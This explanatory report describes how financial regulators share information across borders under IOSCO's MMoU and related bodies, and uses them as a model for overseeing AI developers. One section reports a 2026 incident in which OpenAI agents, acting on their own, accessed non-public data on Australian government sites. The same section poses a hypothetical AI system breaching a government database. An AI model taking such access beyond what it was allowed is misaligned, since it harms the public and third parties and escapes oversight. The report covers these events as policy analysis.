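# Cross-border supervisory cooperation in finance as a model for sharing information about AI developers

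## Why national regulators need information held abroad

Cross-border supervisory cooperation means that financial regulators in different countries obtain information about firms and share it with one another. They do this because finance is international but the law governing it is mostly national. A broker may have its head office in one country, keep its records in a second and serve customers in a third, while each regulator draws its powers from a statute written for one territory. No worldwide body can order a regulator to help a foreign one, but regulators routinely help each other under written procedures they have developed over several decades.

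Regulators mostly exchange compelled information, meaning documents, data or testimony that a national authority has the legal power to demand. A securities regulator that suspects a domestic broker of fraud can require the broker's account records and penalise the broker for refusing. The same demand is much harder to enforce abroad, because a state may not send officials to search premises or enforce orders in another state without permission. A company with no office, licence or assets in the regulator's country can often ignore the demand.

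In a simple share fraud, the victims might live in one country, while the salesmen telephone them from another and the money ends up in a bank account in a third. The regulator in the victims' country has the complaints and good reason to act, but it cannot force the bank to hand over its records. The regulator in the bank's country could get those records with a single letter, but no victims live there, and it may not know about the fraud.

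The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 exposed the same mismatch among much larger firms. *Principles Regarding Cross-Border Supervisory Cooperation* (2010), published by IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators, noted that investment banks, rating agencies and hedge funds kept much of their data, staff and capital in several jurisdictions, while oversight remained "a local affair". Regulators sometimes had incomplete information, partly because the rest was held in other countries. This is the regulators' own account of their difficulties, and they acknowledged that the causes of the crisis were still disputed, but it is hard to doubt that some of the information they needed was held abroad.

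National regulators need information held abroad mostly in two situations. In one, a firm has a foreign affiliate whose losses or misconduct could cause problems in the firm's home country. In the other, a single firm sells its services in many countries and answers to a regulator in each. In banking, the home supervisor is the authority of the country where the firm has its head office or parent company, and a host supervisor is the authority of another country where the firm operates.

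### Three ways to obtain it

A regulator can require a firm, as a condition of its licence, to supply certain records wherever those records are held. Many regulators rely on this method, which needs no help from foreign authorities. It also reaches firms with no local office, since selling remotely to a country's investors usually brings a firm under that country's law.

Its weakness is that the regulator sees only what the firm chooses to send. IOSCO pointed to recent scandals in which firms had given regulators and auditors forged documents and falsified data. To catch a forgery, someone must compare it with an independent record, such as a bank's own statement of a balance that the firm claims to hold. That record may be abroad, with a bank that never applied for a licence. Even accurate figures can mislead a regulator who does not know the foreign market they come from. Some countries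 also have blocking laws, which restrict what firms may give directly to foreign regulators, so a firm may promise one government information that another forbids it to hand over.

A stricter version of the same method is to require firms to carry out the critical parts of their business inside the country, where the regulator can inspect them in person. IOSCO called this "superficially attractive" but warned that markets would fragment if many countries adopted it. It also depends on the country's bargaining power, because a firm will rebuild its operations to stay in a very large market but may leave a small one.

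The second method is to ask the foreign regulator. The requesting authority explains what it needs and why. The other authority then takes the material from its files, or obtains it using its own national powers, and sends it on. Because officials act only within their own territory, neither side infringes the other country's sovereignty. The two sides usually agree on the procedure beforehand in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how they intend to cooperate that is not legally binding. The United States Securities and Exchange Commission's *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators* (2017) explains that such a memorandum sets the terms for sharing non-public information and keeping it confidential.

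For a long time regulators signed these memoranda bilaterally. The SEC had signed them with the authorities of 20 countries before 2002, when IOSCO created a single multilateral memorandum, the MMoU, that all its members could join. A single text requires far less negotiation, because 130 jurisdictions would need 8,385 bilateral agreements to cover every pair.

Regulators can also combine the two methods by making access to their market depend on the foreign regulator's willingness to help. Markets Media described two such rules in an older report. Hong Kong's securities regulator expected overseas companies seeking a listing to come from jurisdictions with reasonable arrangements for regulatory cooperation. India let foreign investors buy Indian shares and mutual funds only if they met certain criteria, including residence in a country that had signed the MMoU or a bilateral memorandum with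 the Indian regulator. Such rules put pressure on governments as well as firms, because companies and investors lose access if their home regulator cannot cooperate.

The remaining option is to give an international body supranational power to collect the information itself, meaning legal authority to bind states or firms without the consent of the national authority concerned. The worldwide bodies in finance operate without such power. A body that had it could reach a firm everywhere with one demand, and no reluctant regulator could block it. But states would first have to agree to hand over the power, and those whose firms hold the most valuable information would give up the most.

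### What the international bodies do

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the authorities that regulate share and bond markets. It says it has over 200 members from 130 jurisdictions, which cover 95% of the world's securities markets. IOSCO publishes principles for regulation and maintains the MMoU. Marcacci's *IOSCO* (2013) calls it a "soft-law body", meaning that its standards guide conduct but aren't legally binding. Its principles gain legal force only when a national legislature or regulator writes them into domestic rules.

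The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does similar work for banks. Its 45 members are central banks and banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by KNF, Poland's financial supervisor. They agree by consensus on minimum standards for the regulation and supervision of banks. Under its *Charter*, the Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, but members undertake to write the standards into domestic law through their own rule-making.

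The Financial Stability Board covers both fields. It took its present form in 2009 at the request of the G20 governments, and its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators as well as the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, IOSCO and the Basel Committee. It looks for weaknesses in the financial system as a whole, coordinates the work of the other bodies and arranges for members to review one another. Its charter is not intended "to create any legal rights or obligations" (Financial Stability Board, 2012).

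The output of these three bodies is more than advice. Members of the Basel Committee promise to adopt its standards by agreed dates and to submit to reviews of whether they have, and the Financial Stability Board reports on how far its members keep their commitments. A government that falls short has to explain itself to its peers. But none of the three bodies has the right to demand documents from a bank. That power stays with national authorities, and the international bodies try to influence how they use it.

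### One case, or a continuing watch

Regulators want foreign information for two purposes, and they have separate arrangements for each. Enforcement cooperation concerns past conduct in a particular case. For example, a regulator that suspects somebody traded on inside information last March might ask a foreign regulator for the records of one account over a few weeks. Such a request is limited to a specific subject and suspected offence, and it comes to an end.

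Supervisory cooperation has no natural end. It concerns the condition of a firm that may have done nothing wrong, including whether it has enough capital, whether its controls work and what risks its foreign offices are taking. IOSCO's definition of supervision covers reviewing filed reports, market surveillance, examinations and any other means by which a regulator confirms day-to-day compliance, "even absent suspicion that a violation may have occurred".

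Enforcement agreements, including the MMoU, usually require the requesting authority to be actively investigating a suspected breach of its own law. A host supervisor that is only worried about a foreign parent company has no suspected breach to cite, so it cannot use these agreements, even though the information would be most useful at this stage. By the time there is an offence to investigate, the firm may have failed. The SEC therefore keeps a second set of memoranda for regulatory cooperation. They cover, among other things, firms registered with both authorities, affiliates within one financial group, and markets in two countries that are owned by the same company.

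Sharing information for supervision has also developed more slowly than sharing it for enforcement. In 2010 IOSCO described a decade of great success in exchanging evidence for enforcement, but supervisors often shared information about a firm's finances, compliance and exposure to risk only ad hoc, if at all. This is probably because supervisory exchange takes more trust and much more staff time. A request for one account's records is easy to judge and complete, whereas an open-ended exchange about an operating firm requires the home supervisor to share unflattering and perhaps unproven impressions, which could do real damage if they leaked.

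IOSCO stressed that each regulator remains responsible for its own markets and investors, whatever help it gets from abroad. Some jurisdictions agree to leave supervision of a foreign firm entirely to its home supervisor, but they can do this only where the two sets of rules are comparable and the law allows it.

### An AI developer in four countries

Suppose now that the firm is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It has its head office in California, a subsidiary in Dublin, a laboratory in London and users in Australia. During a test, one of its systems, acting on its own, gets into an Australian government database. The logs are in California, the researchers who know how the system behaved in earlier tests are in London, and the contracts with European customers are in Dublin. The Australian authorities can see the damage but have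 very little other information. In banking terms, the home supervisor would be an American authority, if one had the task, and the Irish, British and Australian authorities would be hosts.

The developer is invented, but a closely similar break-in happened in 2026. Agents from OpenAI, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, gained access to data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, they breached a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government didn't know until the company emailed the responsible agency in September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company had waited because it wanted more facts first, and that this had been a mistake. He accepted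 that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

Australian legislators then found out how much depends on a foreign company's willingness to answer. A Senate inquiry asked the chief executives of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic to appear on 1 October. Both declined that date, as Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, and each side said the invitation had come too late. Five days later, OpenAI sent Kwon to a different committee, and Anthropic's representatives spoke to that committee by video link. A parliamentary committee is not a regulator, and the companies did eventually answer questions. But when Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had looked for similar incidents in Australian government systems and found none, the committee had no records of its own to check his answer, much like a securities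 regulator that has only the broker's copy of the accounts.

The remedies under discussion in Australia resemble those used in finance. The government is considering requiring companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents directly to it, which both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome. Cybersecurity agencies want Australia to let frontier developers train models in the country so that the government gains "access and influence", a milder version of the rule that critical operations must be local. Neither measure would let an Australian official check a company's account against its logs in California. The official would still need an American counterpart with the power to obtain them.

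Regulators in different countries do not automatically help each other. Bennett (2026), in *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators*, looked at how online safety regulators dealt with xAI after a scandal over the use of its chatbot, Grok, to make "nudified" images. They were facing the same company at the same time, yet they appeared to have coordinated little in practice and shared no supervisory intelligence. Bennett blames differences in legal frameworks and strict duties of confidentiality, among other things. He thinks regulators can overcome these without a treaty or a new United Nations institution, and takes the Basel Committee as his example. His case is plausible, but it relies on a growing number of countries already having an online safety regulator with formal powers. An AI authority, meaning any public body charged with overseeing or testing AI developers, may not have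 the power to compel anything.

IOSCO listed legal limits on obtaining and sharing information as the first obstacle to supervisory cooperation, followed by regulators' own reluctance. Regulators feared that they would give up their responsibilities, lose control over domestic firms, or spend scarce staff on other people's problems. IOSCO countered that cooperation is reciprocal, because an authority that helps today will soon want help itself. An Australian official with questions about the developer in California would therefore need to find out whether each possible counterpart in Washington, Dublin or London has the power to obtain the information, is allowed to pass it on, and has any reason to do so.

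## How a request for evidence works under the IOSCO agreement

Securities regulators settle most of the terms for sharing evidence before a case arises, by signing IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (MMoU, 2002). The MMoU sets out what evidence each signatory can obtain for the others, how they should ask for it and when that signatory may refuse. It is about nine pages long without its appendices and covers insider dealing, market manipulation and other securities fraud, the sale of securities to investors, and the business of brokers, funds, exchanges and clearing houses.

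### Bilateral agreements before 2002

Little in the MMoU was new to the regulators who signed it. IOSCO members had passed resolutions on cooperation in 1986, 1989 and 1994, and in 1991 they adopted principles for memoranda between pairs of regulators. According to an SEC staff outline (2004), those principles already called on regulators to use their full domestic powers to help one another and to keep the information they received confidential. In 1997 members turned to record-keeping because they differed widely in what they could collect and share. For example, a regulator couldn't share the name of the person behind an account if no law required the broker to record it.

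Regulators then put the principles into practice through bilateral agreements. By 2004 the SEC had more than 30 memoranda with foreign authorities, each fitted to the other country's market and its regulator's powers. SEC staff thought the negotiations were useful because each side learned a great deal about what the other needed and could do. The staff also worked without memoranda, through informal contacts in places such as Austria, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. They thought cooperation depended most on national laws that let regulators obtain information and pass it on.

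IOSCO (2022) later called the resulting network complicated and cumbersome, but parts of it survive. Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, lists its foreign partners in *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*. The list includes a June 1994 arrangement with the Netherlands and a September 1996 memorandum with New Zealand, each alongside the MMoU. For Malta, Mexico and Nigeria, it shows only the MMoU.

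IOSCO counted 131 signatories to the MMoU in its work programme for 2026. Linking every pair of them separately would take 8,515 bilateral agreements (131 × 130 / 2). Belize's financial regulator, the latest to join according to Mondo Visione, gained all the others as partners with one signature. Bilateral memoranda are still useful when two regulators can give each other more help than the MMoU requires. The SEC recommends negotiating a new one only in that case, for example with an authority that can obtain telephone and internet records.

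### Asking for the client's name

An invented case involving two fictional countries, Arden and Belmar, shows how a request works. Corvane, a drug-maker whose shares trade in Arden, announces on a Monday that a larger rival will buy it, and its share price jumps from $10 to $14. Arden's securities regulator reviews the previous week's trades and finds that a broker in Belmar bought 200,000 shares on the Thursday and Friday. Whoever ordered those purchases has made $800,000. The regulator has a list of the people who knew about the takeover in advance, but the exchange's records name only the broker, not its client.

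The SEC had a similar problem in 2004. Somebody had bought call options on shares of InVision Technologies immediately before General Electric announced it would buy the company for about $900 million. Call options gain value when the share price rises. The SEC obtained a court freeze on about $2.7 million before it could identify the buyers, whom its complaint called "unknown purchasers". It worked on the case with the British and Italian regulators.

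Arden's regulator, as the requesting authority, writes to the contact office of its counterpart in Belmar. Paragraph 8 of the MMoU sets out what the letter must contain.

| Required contents | Arden's letter |
|---|---|
| The facts behind the investigation and the purpose of the request | The takeover, the price jump and the broker's purchases; Arden wants to know whether the buyer had inside information |
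| The help sought and why it would be useful | The client's identity, three months of account records and a statement from whoever gave the orders |
| Anything known that would help to find the evidence or the people who hold it | The broker's name and the time and size of each order |
| Any special precautions | The broker should not alert its client |
| The laws that may have been broken | Arden's ban on insider dealing |

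These requirements prevent Arden from asking for every account at the broker in the hope of finding something. It has to describe a particular suspicion and explain how the evidence would help. It doesn't have to prove the suspicion, because the evidence that would do so is in Belmar. The letter names laws that "may have been violated", and the MMoU doesn't require Arden to get a court's approval before sending it.

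In an emergency, Arden can make the request by telephone and confirm it afterwards in a signed document. If the work looks expensive, the two authorities consult, but the MMoU contains no rule on who pays. It also sets no deadline for the reply.

### Obtaining the records

Belmar's regulator, the requested authority, first sends whatever is already in its files. It then uses its own compulsory powers and procedures to order the broker to produce the rest (paragraph 9).

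Under paragraph 6(a), the MMoU is not intended to create legally binding obligations or override domestic law, so Arden can't sue Belmar for refusing. But the broker isn't free to refuse, because it faces an order under Belmar's own statute and penalties if it doesn't comply. Paragraph 6(d) gives private persons no right to block a request, so the broker and its client can't use the MMoU to do so, though they keep any rights they have under Belmar's law.

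Paragraph 7(b) describes the records that signatories must be able to obtain:

- records from the time of the trades that are complete enough to reconstruct every transaction in securities and derivatives, including money moving in and out of the related bank and brokerage accounts
- records that identify the account holder and the beneficial owner (the person who really owns what is held in another's name), with the amount, time and price of each trade and the individual and firm that handled it
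- information on who owns or controls companies and other entities formed in the requested authority's country.

Arden needs all of these records. The broker's file shows that the account belongs to Quill Ltd, a Belmar company, and the ownership records show that Quill belongs to a local dentist. Quill's bank statements show that $2 million, just enough to pay for the shares, arrived on the Wednesday from a bank in a third country, Calder. Arden sends a second request, this time to Calder's regulator, which has also signed the MMoU, and learns that the money came from a lawyer who was advising Corvane's buyer and whose name is on Arden's list.

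Under paragraph 9(b), signatories promise to demand records from anyone who may have them. A regulator with powers over only licensed brokers could not have demanded records from Quill's bank. The SEC, for example, can compel evidence for a foreign regulator from banks, telephone companies, internet providers and private individuals, whether or not it regulates them.

A regulator may provide more than the minimum listed in paragraph 7(b), but signatories don't promise to freeze money. That would matter a great deal to Arden if the dentist began to empty the account. When a company insider moved about $180 million from fraudulent share sales to the Isle of Man, the SEC and American prosecutors asked the island's attorney general to obtain a court order over the funds. A later IOSCO agreement, the EMMoU, adds help with freezing assets and obtaining audit papers and some telephone and internet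 records, but fewer regulators have signed it.

### Taking a statement

The records show that the lawyer paid for the shares, but not what he told the dentist, so Arden asks for a statement. Under paragraph 9(c), Belmar's regulator will question anyone who was directly or indirectly involved or who may have useful information. Help under the MMoU includes compelling a statement and, where the law permits, taking testimony under oath.

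Belmar's officials conduct the interview under Belmar's rules. An investigator from Arden may attend if Belmar's law allows it, and may give a Belmar official questions to ask the witness (paragraph 9(d)). This helps because an official who knows the case only from a letter might not notice that an answer contradicts an email in Arden's file. But if Belmar's law lets witnesses stay silent where Arden's doesn't, Arden has to accept the silence.

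The dentist admits that his brother-in-law, the lawyer, told him what to buy. Arden can now take the lawyer to court, subject to the MMoU's limits on how it may use and disclose the evidence.

While going through Quill's account, Belmar's staff notice that Quill also bought shares just before a takeover in a fourth country, Dunmore. Dunmore's regulator suspects nothing, so it hasn't asked for information. Under paragraph 13, signatories undertake to make all reasonable efforts to send each other such information without a request. Each signatory decides for itself what is likely to help the others. IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024* mentions a new paper on best practice in unsolicited assistance, so the organisation evidently thinks its members could do this better.

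### When the conduct is lawful in the other country

Suppose Belmar bans insider dealing by a company's directors and staff but not by people they tip off, so the dentist has broken no Belmar law. Extradition treaties commonly require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and a similar rule here would end Arden's case.

Paragraph 7(c) rules out that objection by barring signatories from refusing help because the conduct under investigation would be lawful in their own country. Without this rule, anyone planning to trade on inside information in Arden could look for the country with the narrowest ban and open an account there. Even between countries with similar bans, lawyers could delay a request by arguing about whether the facts met both definitions. Belmar's regulator does not have to decide that question. Under paragraph 12, the two authorities also define the MMoU's terms by the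 requesting authority's law, unless doing so would exceed the requested authority's legal powers.

A regulator can keep this promise only if its national law allows it. A statute might let Belmar's regulator issue orders only when it suspects a breach of Belmar's law, and the MMoU does not override statutes. In the United States, by contrast, Congress allowed the SEC to investigate for a foreign regulator even when the conduct would not break American law. The SEC must consider whether the foreign regulator would do the same in return and whether helping would harm the American public interest.

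The issue still causes trouble in other countries. A 2023 IOSCO workshop on using the MMoU had a session topic called "independent interest". In this field, the phrase usually refers to a rule that a regulator may use its powers for a foreign authority only when it has its own interest in the case. Such a rule would require a regulator to turn down many ordinary requests, including Arden's.

### Grounds for refusal

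Paragraph 6(e) allows the requested authority to refuse on four grounds:

- Helping would require it to break its own country's law.
- Its country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has imposed final punishment on them for the same charges. The requesting authority can still obtain help by showing that it seeks a different kind of sanction that would not duplicate the first.
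- The request does not follow the terms of the MMoU.
- Refusal is justified by "public interest or essential national interest".

The second ground protects people from double punishment, and Arden can resolve the third by rewriting its letter. The last ground is much broader, because the MMoU doesn't define either kind of interest. If Quill belonged to the brother of Belmar's finance minister, Belmar's regulator might say that an investigation would harm the country's essential national interest, and Arden could not ask a court or arbitrator to decide whether that was true. Without such a clause, governments probably would not have let so many regulators sign, but it makes the MMoU least dependable when the evidence is politically sensitive.

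A requested authority that refuses, or that cannot help under its own law, must give its reasons and consult the requesting authority. Arden can then use those reasons to decide whether to supply missing facts, narrow the request or try another route, such as a treaty between prosecutors. Paragraph 6(c) leaves regulators free to use other methods. IOSCO can also take up repeated refusals under its procedures for members that fail to comply.

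A signatory can also leave on 30 days' notice, though it is expected to finish helping with requests it has already received. Most signatories have a reason to stay because they need help from other members too. In the 2003 fiscal year, for example, SEC staff sent 309 requests abroad and responded to 344. This incentive is weaker for a regulator that receives many requests but rarely makes any, as might happen in a small country with a large offshore finance industry.

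### How often regulators use it

Signatories made 56 requests in 2003, 526 in 2006, 5,532 in 2021 and 6,359 in 2024, and about 63,000 in all by the end of 2024. Requests grew by an average of about 29% a year from 2003 to 2021 and about 5% a year from 2021 to 2024. In its 2022 release, IOSCO correctly described the increase from 56 to 5,532 as almost a hundredfold, but gave the period as eight years instead of eighteen.

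IOSCO often calls these figures exchanges of information, but its *Annual Report 2021* describes them as requests made. They include requests under the EMMoU, which numbered 1,333 in 2021. The report for 2023 is less clear, because it gives 6,176 MMoU requests and then 1,438 under the EMMoU "in addition". The larger figure probably includes the smaller one, as it did in 2021. Otherwise the 2023 total would be 7,614, and the combined figure of 6,359 for 2024 would mean a sharp fall that IOSCO never mentions. IOSCO collected the numbers by hand until 2017, so small differences between the early years mean little.

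The early figures also exaggerate the growth of cooperation as a whole. In 2003, all the signatories together made 56 requests under the MMoU, while the SEC alone was sending more than 300 a year through all its channels. Nearly all of those must have gone through bilateral memoranda, criminal-law treaties or informal contacts. By 2004 SEC staff were relying increasingly on the MMoU. Some of the later growth must be requests that would previously have gone through other channels, and some of it comes from new members, as the number of signatories rose from 26 in 2004 to 130 in 2024.

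Still, 6,359 requests in a year is a lot of work, and the number helps explain why a single agreement is useful. Even if each request had come from a different pair of signatories, over 2,000 pairs would have exchanged nothing that year. Few regulators would spend months negotiating a memorandum with a country whose help they might never need, but a fraudster can choose that country.

Regulators that have signed the MMoU may not use it much in a new field. IOSCO's 2025 review of crypto-asset regulation found that authorities made relatively limited use of existing ways to share information across borders, even though most large crypto firms operate worldwide. The review attributed this to national rules that were still being developed, and suggested improving cooperation beyond enforcement as well.

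### Refusals, delay and usefulness

IOSCO's published totals count every request, whether or not it was answered. The totals don't show how many requests the signatories refused, how long they took to answer, or whether the evidence helped decide a case. Outsiders can seldom find this out, because signatories keep individual requests confidential.

The evidence that the MMoU is useful comes mainly from the regulators. The SEC says that it has helped the agency obtain information faster and from more countries, and has given countries without the necessary powers a reason to pass new laws. Markets Media's *Global market abuse enforcement drive ramped up as Iosco shames regulators* reported IOSCO's claim that regulators could now investigate cross-border cases they could not have investigated ten years earlier. The SEC and IOSCO both have an interest in the MMoU's reputation, but the SEC would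 have little reason to keep sending requests that achieved nothing.

Slow responses are a problem for some members. The 2023 workshop also discussed response times, and in 2024 IOSCO prepared a paper to support timely sharing. The most detailed public record of a delay comes from a dispute between the SEC and the Chinese affiliates of large accounting firms. The SEC was investigating companies that the firms had audited and wanted the auditors' working papers, which show how an auditor checked a company's accounts.

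The SEC sent three requests under the MMoU to the China Securities Regulatory Commission, in June 2010, June 2011 and August 2012. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Opposition to Respondents' Motion* (2014) describes what followed. Between June 2010 and March 2013 the SEC communicated 54 times with the Chinese regulator about audit papers, including in three face-to-face meetings. The papers for the first request arrived after about 40 months and those for the second after about 28. The second set apparently lacked the audit team's internal emails, although the SEC had asked for communications.

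The third request, about a software company called Longtop Financial Technologies, took about eleven months and produced more than 200,000 pages. By then the SEC had also bypassed the Chinese regulator and demanded the papers from the audit firms under an American statute. When the firms refused, it went to court over Longtop and brought proceedings against them. The MMoU allowed this because it leaves signatories free to use other methods. The Longtop papers arrived in July 2013, as the hearing against the firms began and as senior American and Chinese officials met for economic talks in Washington. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the MMoU request achieved by itself.

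The audit firms argued that the deliveries proved the SEC could get what it needed through the Chinese regulator. The SEC's lawyers replied that the firms had a separate duty to hand over the papers, whatever the regulator did. In January 2014 an administrative law judge agreed with the lawyers and barred four of the firms from practising before the SEC for six months. The firms asked the Commission to review the decision.

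This account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the requests were unusual because they sought audit papers, which paragraph 7(b) doesn't mention. Such a request is harder than one for the name on a brokerage account. The case shows that a signatory can leave another waiting for more than three years without formally refusing, but not how long an ordinary request takes. The firms and the SEC eventually settled, and an SEC official called the settlement a milestone in obtaining documents from China, one she hoped would be "enduring".

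## How IOSCO tests a regulator's legal powers before admitting it

Before a regulator can join the MMoU, other IOSCO members read its country's laws and decide whether those laws allow the regulator to do what the MMoU requires. If a power is missing, the regulator has to wait until its government or legislature provides it. The MMoU doesn't oblige any country to change its laws, but this entry test, together with growing pressure to pass it, has probably led dozens of countries to change theirs.

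### Nine questions about national law

Under Appendix B of IOSCO's MMoU, an applicant answers nine questions, identifies the legal provisions behind each answer and attaches copies of them.

| Question | What the applicant has to explain |
|---|---|
| 1 | How it can obtain trading and bank records, clients' names and the ownership of local companies |
| 2 | How it can take or compel statements |
| 3 | How it can pass this evidence, and material already in its files, to foreign authorities |
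| 4 | Whether it can do so for every subject the MMoU covers, from insider dealing to clearing houses |
| 5 | Whether it can help when it has no interest of its own in the case |
| 6 | Which records firms must keep, and for how long |
| 7 | Whether any secrecy or blocking law restricts what it can collect or send |
| 8 | Whether its law limits what foreign authorities may do with the evidence |
| 9 | How it keeps foreign requests and evidence confidential |

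A regulator needs all of these powers to complete the kind of request described earlier. For example, a regulator that can demand bank records but may not send them abroad satisfies question 1 but not question 3. Question 6 covers how long records must be kept, because a power to demand them is of little use if brokers may destroy them after a month. IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the MMoU gives five years as the normal period.

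Under the guidance, applicants should also provide details that a general statute might not include. They should explain what they can do if somebody refuses to hand over records, including somebody they don't regulate. They should also describe every kind of company or trust that people can set up in their country and how its ownership is transferred. Transfers matter especially for bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so a company's register may not show the real owner.

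An applicant doesn't have to hold every power itself. If only another public body can demand bank records, the applicant can rely on that body, provided it will act for foreign regulators, respect the MMoU's rules on confidentiality and apply no stricter grounds for refusal. The other body usually has to confirm this in writing.

The standard for statements is low. The MMoU uses the phrase "taking or compelling" a statement, and IOSCO accepts in its guidance a regulator that can take one only from a willing witness. Belmar's regulator, in the earlier example, could therefore have joined without any power to make the dentist talk.

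### From the questionnaire to a new law

The application goes to one of seven verification teams, whose members are officials from signatories with experience in enforcement and in sharing evidence across borders. IOSCO tries to balance each team by region, language and knowledge of different legal systems. The team questions the applicant, often more than once, and shows it a draft report. The Screening Group, which includes all seven teams, then makes a recommendation.

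The chairs of IOSCO's Board, its committee for growth and emerging markets, and its Monitoring Group (which consists of all the signatories) decide whether to admit an applicant. An applicant can make its case before being refused and can ask the Board to review a refusal. The whole process takes several months, partly because the Screening Group meets only three times a year.

An applicant that is refused receives a written list of the provisions it cannot meet. If Belmar's regulator had been able to investigate only breaches of Belmar's own law, it would have failed question 5, and the Screening Group would have told it why. It could then have written to IOSCO committing to seek the missing power. IOSCO keeps a list of members that have made this commitment, attached to Appendix B, and publishes their names if they agree.

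The regulator can use the written refusal to show its finance ministry the specific section of law that foreign experts consider inadequate, rather than asking for better international cooperation in general. IOSCO lets the country choose how to fix the problem, and the Screening Group will comment on a draft bill if asked. Once the law has changed, the regulator updates the relevant answers, confirms that the rest are still correct and applies again.

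Joining the list may also help a regulator get some assistance from foreign authorities in the meantime. In many countries, a regulator considers whether a foreign authority is willing to cooperate before deciding whether to help it, and IOSCO suggests that a public commitment is evidence of willingness. This is plausible, although a regulator can easily commit to seeking a new law, and its legislature may never pass one.

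### Pressure to sign

At first, members could avoid the test by not applying. In April 2005, almost three years after IOSCO adopted the MMoU, only 27 had signed, according to Investment Executive's *Securities groups pledge greater cross-border co-operation*. That month the Presidents Committee, made up of the heads of IOSCO's ordinary and associate members, gave every member with primary responsibility for securities regulation until 1 January 2010 either to qualify to sign or to commit to seeking the necessary powers.

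IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents Committee* (2005) also made signature a condition for new members. Iceland, the Maldives, Saudi Arabia and Syria, for example, passed the screening in 2010 before IOSCO decided on their membership applications.

In June 2010 IOSCO announced that it had met its target. Mondo Visione reported that 96% of IOSCO's 115 members had either met the requirements or committed to changing their laws. By other figures published that month, IOSCO had accepted only 67 jurisdictions, or 58% of the members, as signatories. The other 43 included in the 96% had gone through screening but still lacked some of the powers.

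In 2010 IOSCO stopped treating a commitment as enough and asked everyone on the Appendix B list to apply for full signature by 1 January 2013. It also called for a public watch list of members that hadn't applied. Two years later it decided to name every member that missed the deadline, while offering technical assistance and political support to those trying to change their laws. When IOSCO published the names, Finextra carried the announcement in *Iosco names and shames non-signatories to MMoU on the exchange of information*.

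In September 2013, 28 members had still not signed the MMoU despite the publicity, Investment Executive reported, so IOSCO began to take away their influence over its decisions. Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* listed the main measures, which IOSCO planned to phase in over twelve months. Members that hadn't signed could no longer nominate candidates for leadership posts, and would lose their places on policy committees and their right to vote. IOSCO justified the measures by arguing that these members' countries were potential safe havens for wrongdoers.

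Some of these regulators wanted to sign but couldn't. The law firm Freshfields' note *IOSCO adopts stick over carrot approach towards non-cooperative regulators* cited a press source who said that strict data privacy laws had prevented many of them from signing. Taking away a regulator's vote doesn't change its country's privacy law, but it may have helped by giving the regulator a concrete loss to describe to its government. Governments also had other reasons to act, including the market-access rules in places such as Hong Kong and India.

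### South Korea's move to full signature

IOSCO's reviewers had found that South Korea's legal system didn't meet all the requirements, and the country's regulator joined the Appendix B list. According to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight Against Cross Border Securities Market*, IOSCO announced in June 2010 that a new assessment had found the gaps closed and that South Korea was now a full signatory. Uruguay made the same move at the same time. Guillermo Larraín, who chaired IOSCO's emerging markets committee, said both countries had amended their legal frameworks to meet the MMoU's standards.

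The announcement didn't identify the statutes that either country changed, so it's hard to know how much the MMoU influenced the changes. Both countries might have wanted stronger securities laws anyway, and G20 governments were calling for more information sharing after the financial crisis. But the sequence is what one would expect if the screening worked, because the reviewers first identified the gaps and later confirmed that new law had filled them.

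Many other countries probably did the same. In June 2010, 43 jurisdictions had made commitments but lacked the full powers. At the end of 2024, the Appendix B list contained only six names, so at least 37 had left it. A few may have satisfied the reviewers without legislation, for instance by arranging to obtain records through another public body. Most had probably changed their laws, since a lack of legal authority had kept them out.

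### How many have signed

In its annual report for 2024, IOSCO counted 130 signatories among 157 eligible members. Of the signatories, 125 were ordinary members and five were associate members. IOSCO also reported that seven of its 129 ordinary members had not signed, which would leave 122 ordinary signatories, not 125. At least one of these figures must be wrong or have been counted differently. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because seven is about 5% of ordinary members whether the total is 129 or 132 (125 plus seven).

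IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026) listed a total of 131 signatories in February. That total may not include Belize, whose signature Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reported in May. If it doesn't, there are now 132.

### Powers on paper

A verification team checks only whether the laws an applicant cites give it the authority it claims. The team doesn't count the applicant's investigators, send it a trial request or ask other regulators how the applicant has treated them. IOSCO also warns applicants that nobody involved in the decision is an expert in interpreting their legislation. The reviewers may well depend on the applicant to tell them if a court has narrowed one of its powers in an obscure judgment.

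IOSCO's description of a signatory requires "legal ability and willingness", but the nine questions test only legal ability. China's regulator must have passed this screening before its long delays over the SEC's requests for audit papers, though the nine questions don't cover such papers.

IOSCO's reviewers concluded in 2010 that Syria's securities regulator met the requirements, and the country was in civil war the following year. The reviewers could not have learned from Syria's statutes whether the regulator would have the staff, safety or political freedom to answer foreign requests during a war.

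Still, it's hard to see how IOSCO could have tested an applicant's willingness to cooperate before admitting it. IOSCO could have looked at how applicants had answered past requests, but many had never had the power to answer one properly. Officials from other countries can at least check statutes without much effort. And a regulator without the power to demand a bank record can't produce one however willing it is, so the screening rules out the most basic cause of failure.

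IOSCO tries to address skill and consistency after admission. The Screening Group publishes opinions for members on what the MMoU means, and the 2026 work programme includes training and reviews of how signatories interpret it. In 2025 a separate committee began a review, with 49 participants, of how members apply IOSCO's principles on enforcement. These measures do not include a second examination that every signatory must pass.

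### When a signatory stops cooperating

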